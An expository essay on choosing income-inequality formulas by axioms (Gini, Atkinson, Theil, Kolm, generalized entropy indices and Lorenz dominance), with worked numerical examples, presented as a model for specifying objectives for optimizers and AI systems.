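# Choosing a Formula for a Disputed Value by Axioms: Inequality Indices as a Model for AI Objectives

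## Defining a disputed value by formula: fiat, axioms and partial rankings

Economic inequality, fairness between groups and the spread of power among people are values with no natural unit. People can agree that inequality should fall and still disagree about which of two societies has more of it. To compare the two in numbers, or to give a computer a target, somebody has to choose a formula. Economists have argued for more than a century about which formula to use for income inequality. Their main tool is the axiom, a requirement on how a formula must behave, which they state before choosing the formula.

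Two inequality formulas can disagree about which of two societies is more unequal. Suppose three people earn 10, 55 and 55 in society A, and three people earn 20, 30 and 70 in society B. The mean income is 40 in both. One common formula, the Gini coefficient, adds up the gaps between all pairs of people and scales the result by the mean. It gives 0.25 for A and 0.28 for B, so B is more unequal. Another formula, one of the Atkinson indices, measures the proportion by which the geometric mean (here the cube root of the three incomes multiplied together) falls below the ordinary mean. It gives 0.22 for A and 0.13 for B, so A is more unequal.

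The two formulas weigh the poor differently, and neither contains a mistake. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains, the Gini corresponds to a sum of incomes weighted by rank, with the poorest person counting most. With three people, the weights are 5, 3 and 1, however poor the poorest person is. The geometric mean responds to the incomes themselves. In A, an extra unit counts five and a half times as much for the person on 10 as for a person on 55. So the Atkinson index reacts strongly to A's one very poor person, while the Gini reacts more to the distance between top and bottom in B.

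An observer describing the two societies can report both numbers. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches the available options for the one with the best score, needs a single score to rank them by. It will turn B into A if it is set to minimize the Gini, and A into B if it is set to minimize the Atkinson index. The instruction "reduce inequality" doesn't specify which index to use.

### Three ways to make the choice

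The quickest way to choose a formula is by fiat, which means adopting one because it is customary or convenient, or because someone in authority has decreed it. Brandolini (2015), in *Gini vs. Dalton*, quotes the economist Branko Milanovic's remark that the Gini is "by far the most popular" index, and then asks whether that settles the matter. Popularity has some value, since a shared formula lets people compare countries and decades. Convenience mattered even to the British economist Hugh Dalton, an early advocate of testing inequality measures against stated principles. When two measures did equally well in Dalton (1920), *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, he leaned slightly towards the one that is easier to draw, which is a version of the Gini. The trouble with fiat is that people who adopt the formula also adopt the weights of 5, 3 and 1, whether or not anyone has thought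 about them.

The axiomatic approach is instead to start with requirements that people can discuss without knowing any formula, such as "taking from the rich to give to the poor lowers inequality", and then work out which formulas meet them.

We can also avoid choosing a single formula by ranking only the pairs of distributions on which all acceptable formulas agree. Suppose that in society B the richest person gives 10 to the middle one, producing society C, with incomes of 20, 40 and 60. Every formula that counts such a transfer as an improvement will rank C as less unequal than B. Dalton also had this idea, noting that when a series of transfers from richer to poorer leads from one distribution to another, we can say with certainty which is less unequal. Economists now usually check this with Lorenz curves, which plot the share of income going to the poorest part of the population. This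 method gives only a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, including A and B. An optimizer that has only the partial ranking to go on gets no instruction about those pairs.

Dalton also advised looking for corroboration from several measures instead of relying on one. This is sensible, but the result depends on which measures are used. The Gini and the Atkinson index both rate C as less unequal than A. A formula that raises each income to the tenth power before adding them up also counts every transfer from richer to poorer as reducing inequality, yet it rates C as *more* unequal, because C's top income is 60 and A's is only 55. Few people would want that formula, but their reason for excluding it would be another axiom. Partial rankings therefore still need axioms to determine which formulas are acceptable.

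### Distributions, indices and theorems

A distribution is a list x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the income of person i. "Income" here can stand for wealth, spending or some other quantity (Cowell 2006, *Inequality*). An index I turns the list into one number, I(x).

Economists mostly read that number as an ordinal ranking, in which the size of the differences carries no meaning. Cowell asks why one shouldn't use the square or the logarithm of the Gini, and observes that people rarely argue formally for one version over another. Squaring 0.25 and 0.28 gives roughly 0.06 and 0.08, so B still ranks above A. Either version is good enough for comparing distributions, but the choice matters when an objective combines inequality with something else, such as total output minus a penalty for inequality. The Gini and its square then imply different trade-offs between the two goals, and axioms that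 concern only order can't determine which trade-off is right.

The word "axiom" can mislead readers who know it from mathematics. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025) write in *What's in an axiom?* that logicians use it for something obviously true, while social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, use it for something "obviously desirable". Proponents of an axiom in this second sense have to argue for it, and others may reject it.

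Axioms lead to two kinds of theorem. A characterization theorem proves that exactly one formula, or one family of formulas, meets a given list of axioms. For example, Cowell reports that scale invariance and a consistency requirement on population subgroups together leave a single family of formulas with one adjustable number. An incompatibility result proves that nothing meets every requirement on the list, either in general or under stated conditions.

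### Five basic axioms

Five axioms come up again and again. Cowell sets all of them out, under slightly different names. The examples start from society B.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who has which income | I(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = I(x₂, x₁, …, xₙ), and so on for every reordering | (70, 20, 30) is as unequal as (20, 30, 70) |
| Population principle | Copying everyone the same number of times leaves inequality unchanged | I(x, x) = I(x), and so on for more copies | (20, 20, 30, 30, 70, 70) is as unequal as (20, 30, 70) |
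| Transfer principle | Moving income from a richer to a poorer person, without making the donor the poorer of the two, lowers inequality | I(…, xᵢ + δ, …, xⱼ − δ, …) < I(x) if xᵢ < xⱼ and 0 < δ ≤ (xⱼ − xᵢ)/2 | (20, 40, 60) is less unequal than (20, 30, 70) |
| Scale invariance | Multiplying all incomes by the same number leaves inequality unchanged | I(λx) = I(x) for every λ > 0 | (40, 60, 140) is as unequal as (20, 30, 70) |
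| Translation invariance | Adding the same amount to all incomes leaves inequality unchanged | I(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = I(x) | (30, 40, 80) is as unequal as (20, 30, 70) |

Dalton used the transfer principle to reject the mean deviation, the average distance of incomes from the mean. Moving 5 from the person on 30 in society B to the person on 20 leaves both with 25. This looks like a clear gain in equality, but the mean deviation stays at 20, because one person has moved towards the mean by as much as the other has moved away.

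Scale invariance and translation invariance are the controversial axioms. Scale invariance seems harmless if multiplying incomes only changes the currency, but less so if everyone in society B becomes twice as rich, since the gap between top and bottom then grows from 50 to 100. Translation invariance ignores the fact that an extra 10 means much more to somebody living on 20 than to somebody living on 70. Cowell wonders whether a change in income shares that reduces inequality in a poor society would still count as a reduction in a prosperous one.

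The two invariance axioms and the transfer principle cannot all hold. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 50. Moving 10 from the richer to the poorer leaves them with 20 and 40, which the transfer principle counts as a fall in inequality. But halving the original incomes and then adding 15 to each also gives 20 and 40, and under the invariance axioms neither step changes inequality.

Dropping translation invariance removes the conflict but still leaves more than one formula. The Gini and Atkinson indices both satisfy the other four axioms, yet they rank A and B differently. Dropping scale invariance instead, and keeping translation invariance, admits other formulas, including the variance. Narrowing the choice to one formula, or one family of formulas, takes further requirements.

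Dalton would have accepted neither invariance axiom. He defined inequality as the welfare a society could get from its income under equal division, divided by the welfare it actually gets. If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, society B scores 1.040, and doubling every income lowers the score to 1.033. Real proportional gains therefore reduce inequality, and equal gains reduce it further, though he added that counting in shillings instead of pounds would not. He checked seven statistical measures against his principles, and none passed the test of proportional gains. He also saw that his definition yields a different measure for every assumption about how income produces welfare. About fifty years later, according to the data centre LIS (2017), Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper developed Dalton's view of inequality as welfare lost through uneven distribution. Serge-Christophe Kolm had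 published similar ideas in 1969, and Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017) recall that he reached them independently. In *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, Amiel and Cowell (1996) argue that Pigou and Dalton had left room for several versions of the transfer principle, that theorists since Atkinson and Kolm have concentrated on one, and that this one may not fit how people perceive inequality.

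### What an axiomatic argument can and cannot show

William Thomson, an economist at the University of Rochester, has written at length about how to do axiomatic work and how not to. In *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007) he asks, for each combination of axioms, whether any rule satisfies all of them and, if so, whether one can describe all the rules that do. He told Chun and Chambers (2021), in *William Thomson*, that the larger goal is to trace the boundary between the combinations of properties that a single rule can satisfy and those that no rule can.

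This makes Thomson wary of characterization theorems, which are the typical product of axiomatic work today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. In *Characterizations and Impossibilities* (2023), he argues that the main objective is to find out what the axioms imply in various combinations and where they trade off against each other, rather than to derive such theorems for particular rules. His warning seems fair, because a researcher who already likes the Gini can look for axioms that single it out. The resulting theorem will be correct, but we will learn little about inequality from it.

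An honest axiomatic argument can still show what a formula commits its users to. *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018) is about models of individual decisions, but it extends its point about persuasion to social choice. A characterization is an equivalence, so it adds no facts about the world. Someone who could see every logical consequence at once would have no use for it, but everyone else learns "what they buy" when they adopt a model. People who adopt the Gini, for instance, accept scale invariance, so they must say that inequality did not change when society B's incomes doubled and the gap between top and bottom went from 50 to 100.

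*On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (Thomson, 2001) treats checking whether the axioms are independent of one another as part of a proper axiomatic study. An axiom is independent of the others if some formula violates it but satisfies all the rest. The variance satisfies anonymity, the population principle and the transfer principle but violates scale invariance, so those three do not imply scale invariance. The mean deviation divided by the mean violates the transfer principle but satisfies the other three. Without such checks, people can end up debating an axiom that the others already imply.

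The axiomatic method cannot show that the axioms are right. Endriss and Schmidtlein say that mathematical tools can't determine which properties are reasonable, and that the arguments have to come from ethics, philosophy or common sense. Thomson told Chun and Chambers that his own test is whether the man on the street would understand the idea behind an axiom and endorse it, at least in some circumstances. He thinks economists can study the consequences of value judgements without making any, and leave the judgements to the policy maker, the bankruptcy judge or the citizens. Economists are probably less neutral than this suggests, because whoever picks the axioms to study has already shaped the choices available. Thomson also defends using less compelling axioms as temporary "crutches" when a problem is otherwise intractable. A reader who wants to treat a characterization as a moral argument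 should check how much it depends on such axioms.

If four plausible axioms lead to a formula that gives an unacceptable result, one can accept the result or give up an axiom, and the theorem doesn't determine which. Endriss and Schmidtlein recount a similar disagreement about incompatibility results. Charles Plott held that philosophical positions must change in response to them, while Philippe Mongin warned against reading too much into them. Making the axioms less rigid may be part of the answer. An axiom is either met or not, but Thomson (2023), in *Parameterizing Axioms; Operators on Spaces of Rules*, suggests giving it an adjustable number, so that one can see how much of one requirement must be given up to keep another. For inequality, adjusting such a number could move the requirement gradually from scale invariance to translation invariance.

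Thomson told Chun and Chambers that the axiomatic method suits problems whose description does not involve too many parameters. A list of incomes is simple enough, but the situations in which an AI system acts are not, so somebody has to simplify them before any axiom applies.

### What an optimizer does with a gap in the formula

A blind spot in a descriptive statistic makes a report misleading, but in an objective it can cause the bad outcome itself, since an optimizer may sacrifice whatever the formula ignores. Suppose a system must maximize some other goal without raising the mean deviation of incomes in society B, where people have 20, 30 and 70. It can take 10 from the poorest person, which is half of that person's income, and give it to the middle one. Incomes are then 10, 40 and 70, and the mean deviation is still 20. If the transfer helps the other goal even slightly, the system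 has an incentive to make it. Requiring the formula to satisfy the transfer principle would have ruled out the mean deviation in advance.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, conclude that no single number should be the only goal of an algorithm whose work has to take sophisticated account of people. They argue that people's values differ and that combining everything into one score can reward strange behaviour even in simple statistical problems. They prefer an approach modelled on the legal system, with prohibitions and quick responses to problems. Their memo offers general arguments and no test of this alternative, but the suggestion has some force, because an optimizer that respects a prohibition can't trade away what it protects. But a prohibition on increasing inequality still requires a way to tell whether inequality has increased,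 and in a move from A to B, one of the Gini and Atkinson indices rises while the other falls.

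## Income inequality: the axioms that separate the Gini, Theil, Atkinson and Kolm indices

Besides the Gini and Atkinson indices, economists who study income inequality often use the coefficient of variation, the Theil index, the mean log deviation and the Kolm index. In the formulas below, n is the number of people, μ is their mean income and log is the natural logarithm. The last two columns show the value of each index for societies A (10, 55, 55) and B (20, 30, 70).

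| Index | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | Σᵢ Σⱼ \|xᵢ − xⱼ\| / (2n²μ) | 0.250 | 0.278 |
| Coefficient of variation | √[(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²] / μ | 0.530 | 0.540 |
| Theil | (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ) log(xᵢ/μ) | 0.176 | 0.139 |
| Mean log deviation | (1/n) Σ log(μ/xᵢ) | 0.250 | 0.140 |
| Atkinson, with ε > 0 | 1 − [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)); for ε = 1, 1 − (geometric mean)/μ | 0.221 (ε = 1) | 0.131 (ε = 1) |
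| Kolm, with κ > 0 | (1/κ) log[(1/n) Σ e^(κ(μ − xᵢ))] | 11.9 (κ = 0.05) | 8.5 (κ = 0.05) |

Cowell lists the same six but prints the exponent of the Kolm index with the opposite sign, which would make the index most sensitive to high incomes.

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The econometrician Henri Theil introduced both logarithmic indices in 1967. The Theil index weights people in proportion to their income, while the mean log deviation weights everyone equally. The Atkinson index is the share of its income that a society could give up without losing welfare if it divided the rest equally. The Kolm index expresses a similar loss as an amount of money per person.

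B is more unequal than A by the Gini and the coefficient of variation, but less unequal by the other four indices. B would also be more unequal by the Kolm index if κ were below about 0.004.

### What the transfer principle removes

All six indices satisfy the transfer principle, so it can't separate them. It does remove two measures that are common in applied work.

The variance of logarithms, which is the variance of the logarithms of incomes, can violate the transfer principle. Suppose five people earn 10, 10, 10, 100 and 200, and the richest gives 50 to the second richest, so that both have 150. The transfer principle requires inequality to fall, but the variance of logarithms rises from 1.73 to 1.76. On a logarithmic scale, 100 is further from 150 than 200 is, so the second richest person moves away from the average by more than the richest moves toward it.

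Economists knew that the variance of logarithms could disagree with Lorenz dominance. In *Lorenz Dominance and the Variance of Logarithms*, Ok and Foster (1997; journal version 1999) report that economists had thought the extent and likelihood of such disagreements "vanishingly small". They found that the disagreement can be extremely large and that its likelihood is far from negligible.

Quantile ratios fail too. The 90–10 ratio divides the income of the person a tenth of the way from the top by the income of the person a tenth of the way from the bottom. For American households, Cowell puts it at 8.6 in 1974 and 11.1 in 2004. The ratio is easy to explain, but it depends on only two incomes. A transfer from someone at the 80th percentile to someone at the 20th leaves it unchanged. If the person at the 10th percentile gives money to someone poorer, the ratio rises because its denominator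 falls.

### Proportions or amounts

Scale invariance rules out the Kolm index. If every income in society B doubles, the Gini stays at 0.278 but the Kolm index rises from 8.5 to 24.4. Translation invariance rules out the other five indices and leaves only the Kolm index. If everyone in B receives an extra 10, the Kolm index stays at 8.5 but the Gini falls to 0.222.

Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, traces the political labels for these two positions to Kolm, who called scale-invariant measures "rightist" and translation-invariant ones "leftist". If everyone in society B gets a 10 per cent pay rise, the three people gain 2, 3 and 7. A rightist measure stays the same. A leftist measure rises because the richest person has gained most, and it would stay the same only if everyone had gained the same amount. The labels fit a growing economy better than a shrinking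 one. If everyone in B loses 10, the leftist measure stays the same, although the poorest person has lost half of their income and the richest a seventh.

Ebert shows how to reach positions between scale invariance and translation invariance by adjusting one number, d. The measure must stay the same when we subtract d from every income, multiply the results by a common factor, and add d back. When d = 0, this requirement is scale invariance, and as d becomes more negative, it approaches translation invariance. With d = −40, for example, society B is as unequal as one with incomes of 50, 65 and 125. The gap between the top and bottom incomes is 75 in that society, compared with 50 in B, but the ratio between them is 2.5 rather than 3.5.

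Positive values of d give what Ebert calls "ultra-rightist" concepts. With d = 1,000, incomes of 2,000 and 4,000 are as unequal as 3,000 and 7,000, even though the richer person's income has grown by 75 per cent and the poorer person's by 50. Ebert expects few people to agree. He also proves that no concepts beyond those he describes are possible, as long as the changes that leave inequality unchanged are linear and fit together consistently.

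Most researchers use scale-invariant measures, partly because the Kolm index needs a κ that matches the unit of income. Switching from pounds to pence can change its ranking unless κ is divided by 100. This practical advantage doesn't make scale invariance the right view of inequality, and survey respondents don't agree on either scale invariance or the Kolm index's translation invariance.

### Deriving the Atkinson family

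The Atkinson index follows from a short chain of requirements on social welfare, although its two exponents, which undo each other, make it look arbitrary at first. Fine (2019) works through the central step in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, and Cowell covers the rest.

1. **A welfare function.** Social welfare is a sum, W = u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ), in which the same function u turns each person's income into a contribution to welfare. More income is better, so u rises. The transfer principle requires an extra unit to count for more when it goes to a poorer person, so u must flatten out as income grows.

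2. **The equally-distributed equivalent.** This is the income ξ which, if everyone had it, would give the same welfare as the actual distribution, so u(ξ) is the average of the u(xᵢ). Because u flattens out, ξ is never above the mean. The proportional shortfall, 1 − ξ/μ, is the inequality index. If u is the logarithm, then ξ is the geometric mean, which is 34.8 in society B. The mean is 40, so unequal division wastes 13 per cent of B's income.

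3. **Scale invariance.** The index must not change when all incomes are multiplied by t. This requires the rate at which society would trade one person's income against another's to depend only on the ratio of the two incomes: u′(x)/u′(y) = u′(tx)/u′(ty) for every t. Cross-multiply, differentiate with respect to t, and set t = 1. The result is x·u″(x)/u′(x) = y·u″(y)/u′(y). The left side contains only x and the right side only y, so both must equal a constant. Call it −ε.

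4. **A power mean.** Solving x·u″(x)/u′(x) = −ε gives u′(x) = x^(−ε), up to a constant factor. So u(x) is x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log x when ε = 1. Putting this back into step 2 gives ξ = [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)), and 1 − ξ/μ is the Atkinson index.

The number ε is the inequality-aversion parameter. For society B the index is 0.07 when ε = 0.5, 0.13 when ε = 1 and 0.23 when ε = 2. As ε grows without limit, ξ approaches the lowest income, and the index approaches 0.5.

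The Kolm index follows from the same steps, with translation invariance in step 3. The trade-off between two people must then stay the same when both incomes rise by the same amount, which makes u″(x)/u′(x) constant. This makes u an exponential function instead of a power, and the index is the shortfall in money, μ − ξ. Cowell points out that both families have counterparts in the theory of risk. A person who would accept a sure 34.8 in place of an equal chance of 20, 30 or 70 has the same function u as a society that puts B's equally-distributed equivalent at 34.8.

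The first assumption in the chain is the strongest, because a sum rules out the idea that a person's income matters more or less depending on what other people have. The Gini's welfare function, μ(1 − Gini), allows this because it weights people by rank. Ebert shows that rank-weighted welfare functions of this kind are compatible with every value of d. In society B, the equally-distributed equivalent under the Gini is 28.9, or 11.1 below the mean. Dividing that shortfall by the mean gives the ordinary Gini, and leaving it as an amount gives a translation-invariant version. A user of the Gini can therefore decide how to weigh the poor separately from how to treat growth. With a sum, the choice between proportions and amounts also changes u.

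### Subgroup decomposability

Economists often want to know how much of a country's inequality lies between regions, age groups or sexes, and how much lies within them. Subgroup decomposability requires an index to answer this exactly, for any division into groups:

I(x) = Σ w_g · I(group g) + I(the distribution in which everyone receives their group's mean)

The first term is inequality within groups, with weights w_g that depend on each group's size and mean income. The second is inequality between groups.

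Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, observed that decomposable measures differ only in these weights. Komarova (2026), in *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures*, states that the standard axioms leave exactly one index for each of the two natural choices of weights. The index is the mean log deviation when the weights are the groups' shares of the population and the Theil index when they are the groups' shares of income.

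Shorrocks (1977), in *On a Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, allowed other weights and found a family with a single adjustable number. Shorrocks (1980), in *The Class of Additively Decomposable Inequality Measures*, then derived the whole class under weaker assumptions. With scale invariance it is the generalized entropy family:

GE(α) = [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (α² − α)

GE(α) approaches the mean log deviation as α approaches 0 and the Theil index as α approaches 1. GE(2) is half the square of the coefficient of variation. The weight on each group is its population share multiplied by (μ_g/μ)^α, where μ_g is the group's mean. These weights are guaranteed to add up to one only when α is 0 or 1.

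Suppose society B is split into two groups, one with the people on 20 and 30 and the other with the person on 70. The mean log deviation is 0.140, of which inequality within the first group contributes 0.014 and the difference between the two group means contributes 0.127. These parts add up exactly before rounding. The Gini also splits exactly here, but only because every member of one group is poorer than every member of the other. If the people on 20 and 70 are grouped together instead, the person on 30 falls between them. The usual formula then assigns 0.139 to inequality within groups and 0.083 to inequality between groups. The Gini for the whole society is 0.278, so a fifth of it is assigned to neither part.

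The weights on inequality within groups have to match the index. Suppose three people earn 0, 60 and 60, and the first two form a group. The Theil index is 0.405. With income shares as weights, the difference between the group means accounts for 0.059 of it. A researcher who uses population shares by mistake will subtract 0.462 for inequality within the group and attribute −0.057 to the difference between the groups. Komarova finds that the coefficient of variation with population weights and the mean log deviation with income weights also produce negative results, and that these can occur in plausible distributions.

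The Gini fails even a weaker axiom that doesn't require overall inequality to be an exact sum. Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, required only that overall inequality can be computed by some formula from the size, mean and inequality of each group. Only the additively decomposable indices, and rescaled versions of them that preserve their rankings, meet this requirement.

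The Atkinson indices are in, because each is a rescaled member of the generalized entropy family. Setting α = 1 − ε, the relation is

Atkinson = 1 − [1 + α(α − 1)·GE(α)]^(1/α)

and, for ε = 1, Atkinson = 1 − e^(−mean log deviation). Cowell's figures for American households provide a check. The mean log deviation rose from 0.352 in 1974 to 0.542 in 2004, and the formula turns these numbers into 0.297 and 0.418, which are the Atkinson values in the same table. One rose by 54 per cent and the other by 41 per cent, even though they always rank distributions identically.

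The Atkinson indices correspond only to values of α below 1. Decomposability and scale invariance also admit the Theil index, the coefficient of variation and indices with higher values of α, including one that raises incomes to the tenth power. A further axiom, transfer sensitivity, removes part of this upper range by requiring a transfer across a given income gap to matter more when it takes place between poorer people. The coefficient of variation fails because it treats a transfer of 1 between people on 1,020 and 1,030 exactly like a transfer of 1 between people on 20 and 30. Only members of the family with α below 2 pass. The Gini also fails, because the effect of a transfer depends on how many people have incomes between those of the giver and the receiver.

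### Six incomes

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* compares two income distributions with the same mean, x = (4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16) and y = (3.4, 6.1, 6, 6.5, 14, 16), in thousands of dollars. The Gini ranks x as more unequal (0.282, against 0.280 for y), but the Atkinson index with ε = 1 ranks y as more unequal (0.132, against 0.127 for x).

In the step from x to y, the poorest person loses 0.6, the person on 5 gains 1.1 and the person on 7 loses 0.5. With six people, the Gini's rank weights are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, from poorest to richest. After re-ranking, the lowest income has fallen by 0.6, the second lowest has risen by 1, the third has risen by 0.1 and the fourth has fallen by 0.5. The weighted sum is −6.6 + 9 + 0.7 − 2.5 = 0.6, a small gain. The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, and it falls because the poorest person's 15 per cent loss and the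 7 per cent loss of the person on 7 together outweigh the 22 per cent gain of the person on 5.

The choice of ε makes no difference here. Every Atkinson index rates y as more unequal, as do the Theil index and the coefficient of variation. Within the generalized entropy family, only an α above about 4.3 agrees with the Gini. (The two Lorenz curves cross, which is why indices that satisfy the transfer principle can disagree at all.)

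The same incomes show one consequence of the Gini not being decomposable. Suppose the three people who start on 4, 5 and 7 form one group and the other three form a second. When x changes to y, the first group's Gini rises from 0.125 to 0.129 while its mean stays the same, and the second group's incomes don't change. Yet the Gini for all six people falls. This violates a requirement that *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* calls subgroup consistency. If inequality rises in one group and doesn't fall in any other, while group sizes and means stay the same, overall inequality should rise. The Atkinson indices meet this requirement even though they aren't exactly additive.

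This could be awkward for a government that monitors inequality by region. The national figure might improve even though no regional office reports an improvement and one reports a deterioration.

### Reasons to keep the Gini

A defender of the Gini can reply that decomposability is the questionable axiom. It implies that we can judge inequality among people earning 4, 5 and 7 without knowing whether anybody else earns 6. But if inequality is bad partly because of where people stand relative to everyone around them, other people's incomes ought to matter.

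The same disagreement arises over the part of the Gini that is neither within-group nor between-group inequality. Komarova recounts that Mookherjee and Shorrocks found this remainder hard to interpret economically in 1982, while Lambert and Decoster later treated it as a sign that the Gini is sensitive to overlap between groups. In Lambert and Decoster's *The Gini Coefficient Reveals More*, the term behaves like a measure of overlap. It shrinks after a transfer from a richer to a poorer member of the same group, and it grows as the poorer group's incomes are scaled up, until the two groups' means are equal. That seems useful to anyone who wants to know how separate two groups are economically.

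In *Subgroup Decomposition of the Gini Coefficient*, Heikkuri and Schief (2026) state axioms for the within-group and between-group terms and show that exactly one decomposition of the Gini satisfies them, with no remainder. The same approach yields the standard decomposition formulas for the generalized entropy family. So the flat claim that the Gini can't be decomposed is no longer accurate. But in the six-income example the total falls from x to y, so under any exact decomposition, either the within-group term falls although inequality has risen in one group and stayed the same in the other, or the between-group term falls although neither mean has changed. The Gini is therefore still unsuitable for users who want decomposability in order to rule out such results.

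The Gini can also be used when some values are zero. If one person has no income, the mean log deviation is infinite and every Atkinson index with ε of 1 or more equals its maximum of 1, whatever the others have. The Gini of (0, 60, 60) is only 0.33. This matters for quantities such as wealth, because many people have none.

The Gini has also been axiomatized. *Theoretical Foundations of Lorenz Curve Orderings* (Aaberge 1993) gives a complete axiomatization based on preferences over Lorenz curves. The collection *The Economic Theory of Income Inequality* reprints an axiomatization of the Gini by Dominique Thon (1982) next to a characterization of the Theil index by James Foster (1983). Because both indices have such theorems, having one is not a reason to prefer either index.

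The complaint that the Gini has fixed weights is easier to meet. David Donaldson and John Weymark published a version with an adjustable parameter in 1980, usually called the extended or single-parameter Gini. Rank people from the poorest (i = 1) to the richest (i = n), and give person i the weight

((n − i + 1)/n)^δ − ((n − i)/n)^δ

The weighted sum of incomes is the equally distributed equivalent income, and the index is the proportion by which it falls short of the mean. When δ = 2, the index is the ordinary Gini.

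When δ is a whole number, the weighted sum is the expected income of the poorest of δ people drawn at random with replacement. The ordinary Gini (δ = 2) is based on the poorer of two people, and δ = 3 on the poorest of three. For three people, moving from δ = 2 to δ = 3 changes the weights from 5, 3 and 1 to 19, 7 and 1. The index then becomes 0.417 for society A and 0.389 for society B, so A is now more unequal, which agrees with the Atkinson index on these two societies. For the six incomes, x is still more unequal at δ = 3, but y is more unequal at δ = 4.

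### Simplicity as a requirement

All the axioms so far concern what inequality is. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, add requirements about what people can understand, because hardly anyone outside the field uses the sophisticated measures. They searched policy documents from development banks and found "average income" in 15,492 of them and the Atkinson index in 122.

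They look for a measure of welfare, which depends on both the level of income and its distribution, and they define simplicity through separate properties. One is that the measure should be a plain average of individual contributions, so that a country's figure is the population-weighted average of its regions' figures. Another is that it should be in units of income, like dollars per day. If everyone has the same income and it rises by a dollar, the measure should rise by a dollar.

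These two properties are incompatible with the transfer principle. When everyone has income a, the average of individual contributions equals one person's contribution at income a. If that average must change dollar for dollar with a, each person's contribution is their income plus a constant, and the average is mean income plus the same constant. Mean income stays the same when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one, but the transfer principle requires the measure to change.

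Kraay and colleagues avoid this result by also allowing the measure to be a ratio of two incomes, with at most one reference income z. If everyone has income a, the ratio must be either a/z or z/a. The first leads back to mean income. The second gives the "welfare gap", the average of z/xᵢ over all individuals. It is the average factor by which incomes must be multiplied to reach z, and lower values are better. With z = 40, it is 1.82 in society A and 1.30 in society B. Kraay and colleagues prove that no other measure satisfies all these properties and the transfer principle.

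The World Bank has adopted the welfare gap as its main measure of shared prosperity, with z set at $25 a day. By the paper's estimates, the global gap fell from 11.1 in 1990 to 5.0 in 2019. The measure can rank countries differently from average income. In 2019, mean income was 42 per cent higher in the United States than in France, but the US welfare gap was also larger, at 1.22 compared with 0.58.

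The welfare gap ranks distributions exactly as the Atkinson measure of welfare with ε = 2 does. That value follows from wanting an average, in familiar units, with one reference income, and wasn't chosen on ethical grounds. Kraay and colleagues acknowledge this and say the restriction isn't too serious because 2 is a plausible value. Still, an ethical question has been settled by convenience, which is close to choosing the value by fiat.

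The lowest incomes have a large effect on the measure. A person on $0.25 a day counts as 100 in the average. If one American in a hundred reported such an income, they would add 1 to the national figure, out of a total of 1.22. Survey incomes that low are often errors or temporary. Kraay and colleagues therefore raise all lower incomes to $0.25, which makes the measure a little less simple than its formula. They report that levels and trends are robust to a plausible range of such floors.

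### Choosing the parameter

Someone who accepts scale invariance, decomposability and transfer sensitivity still has to pick an α below 2. Even the choice between 0 and 1 is partly ethical. The mean log deviation (α = 0) weights inequality within a group by the group's share of the population. The Theil index (α = 1) weights it by the group's share of income, so inequality among the poor counts for less because they are poor. In society B, the group with incomes of 20 and 30 contains two thirds of the people and has five twelfths of the income, so inequality within it gets a weight of 0.67 under the mean log deviation and 0.42 under the Theil index.

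A thought experiment makes the Atkinson parameter ε easier to discuss. Suppose we take a small sum from one person and give it to another with half the income, but some of the money is lost on the way. An extra dollar for the poorer person counts 2^ε times as much as one for the richer person. The loss can therefore be up to 29 per cent with ε = 0.5, half with ε = 1, and three quarters with ε = 2 before the transfer does more harm than good.

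Kraay and colleagues collect several estimates of the value that people hold. A cross-country study found a mean of 1.92. Surveys by Olivier Sterck, one of the paper's authors, found 2.11 among experts and 2.41 among the public in Kenya, India, South Africa and the United States. Maya Eden and Luis Freitas used data on what people consume to estimate 0.6 to 1.2 for the United States. At 0.6, about a third of the money may be lost in the thought experiment, and at 2.41 about four fifths. Those values would support very different tax systems, so calling 2 a central value hides substantial disagreement. Even a precise estimate would only measure how averse to inequality people are, which may differ from how averse they should be.

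*A controversial proposal concerning inequality measurement* looks for the answer in existing policy. It gives axioms for a policy maker's preferences that lead to linear inequality measures, a class that includes the Gini. It also gives a way to measure how "equality minded" the policy maker is. It then infers the preferences from the tax system, assuming that taxes demand an equal sacrifice from everyone. The resulting number at least comes from public decisions instead of a researcher's taste. But if lobbying has lowered taxes on the rich, the inferred preferences will reflect the lobbying too.

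## Lorenz curves: ranking distributions without choosing an index

Society C, with incomes of 20, 40 and 60, is less unequal than society B, with 20, 30 and 70. We can tell this without picking a value of ε, because a transfer of 10 from the richest person to the middle one turns B into C. Lorenz curves identify all the pairs of distributions that can be ranked this way.

To draw the curve, line people up from poorest to richest and record the share of total income that the poorest part of the line has. If x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ are the sorted incomes, the height of the curve after the k poorest people is

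L(k/n) = (x₍₁₎ + … + x₍ₖ₎) / (x₍₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₎)

Straight lines join the points. When all incomes are equal, the curve is a diagonal. The Gini is twice the area between that diagonal and the actual curve.

One distribution Lorenz-dominates another if its curve is nowhere lower and somewhere higher. In society B, the poorest person has 17 per cent of the income and the poorest two have 42 per cent. In C the figures are 17 and 50, so C dominates B. In society A (10, 55, 55) the figures are 8 and 54. A's curve starts below the other two and then rises above them, so dominance doesn't rank A against B or C.

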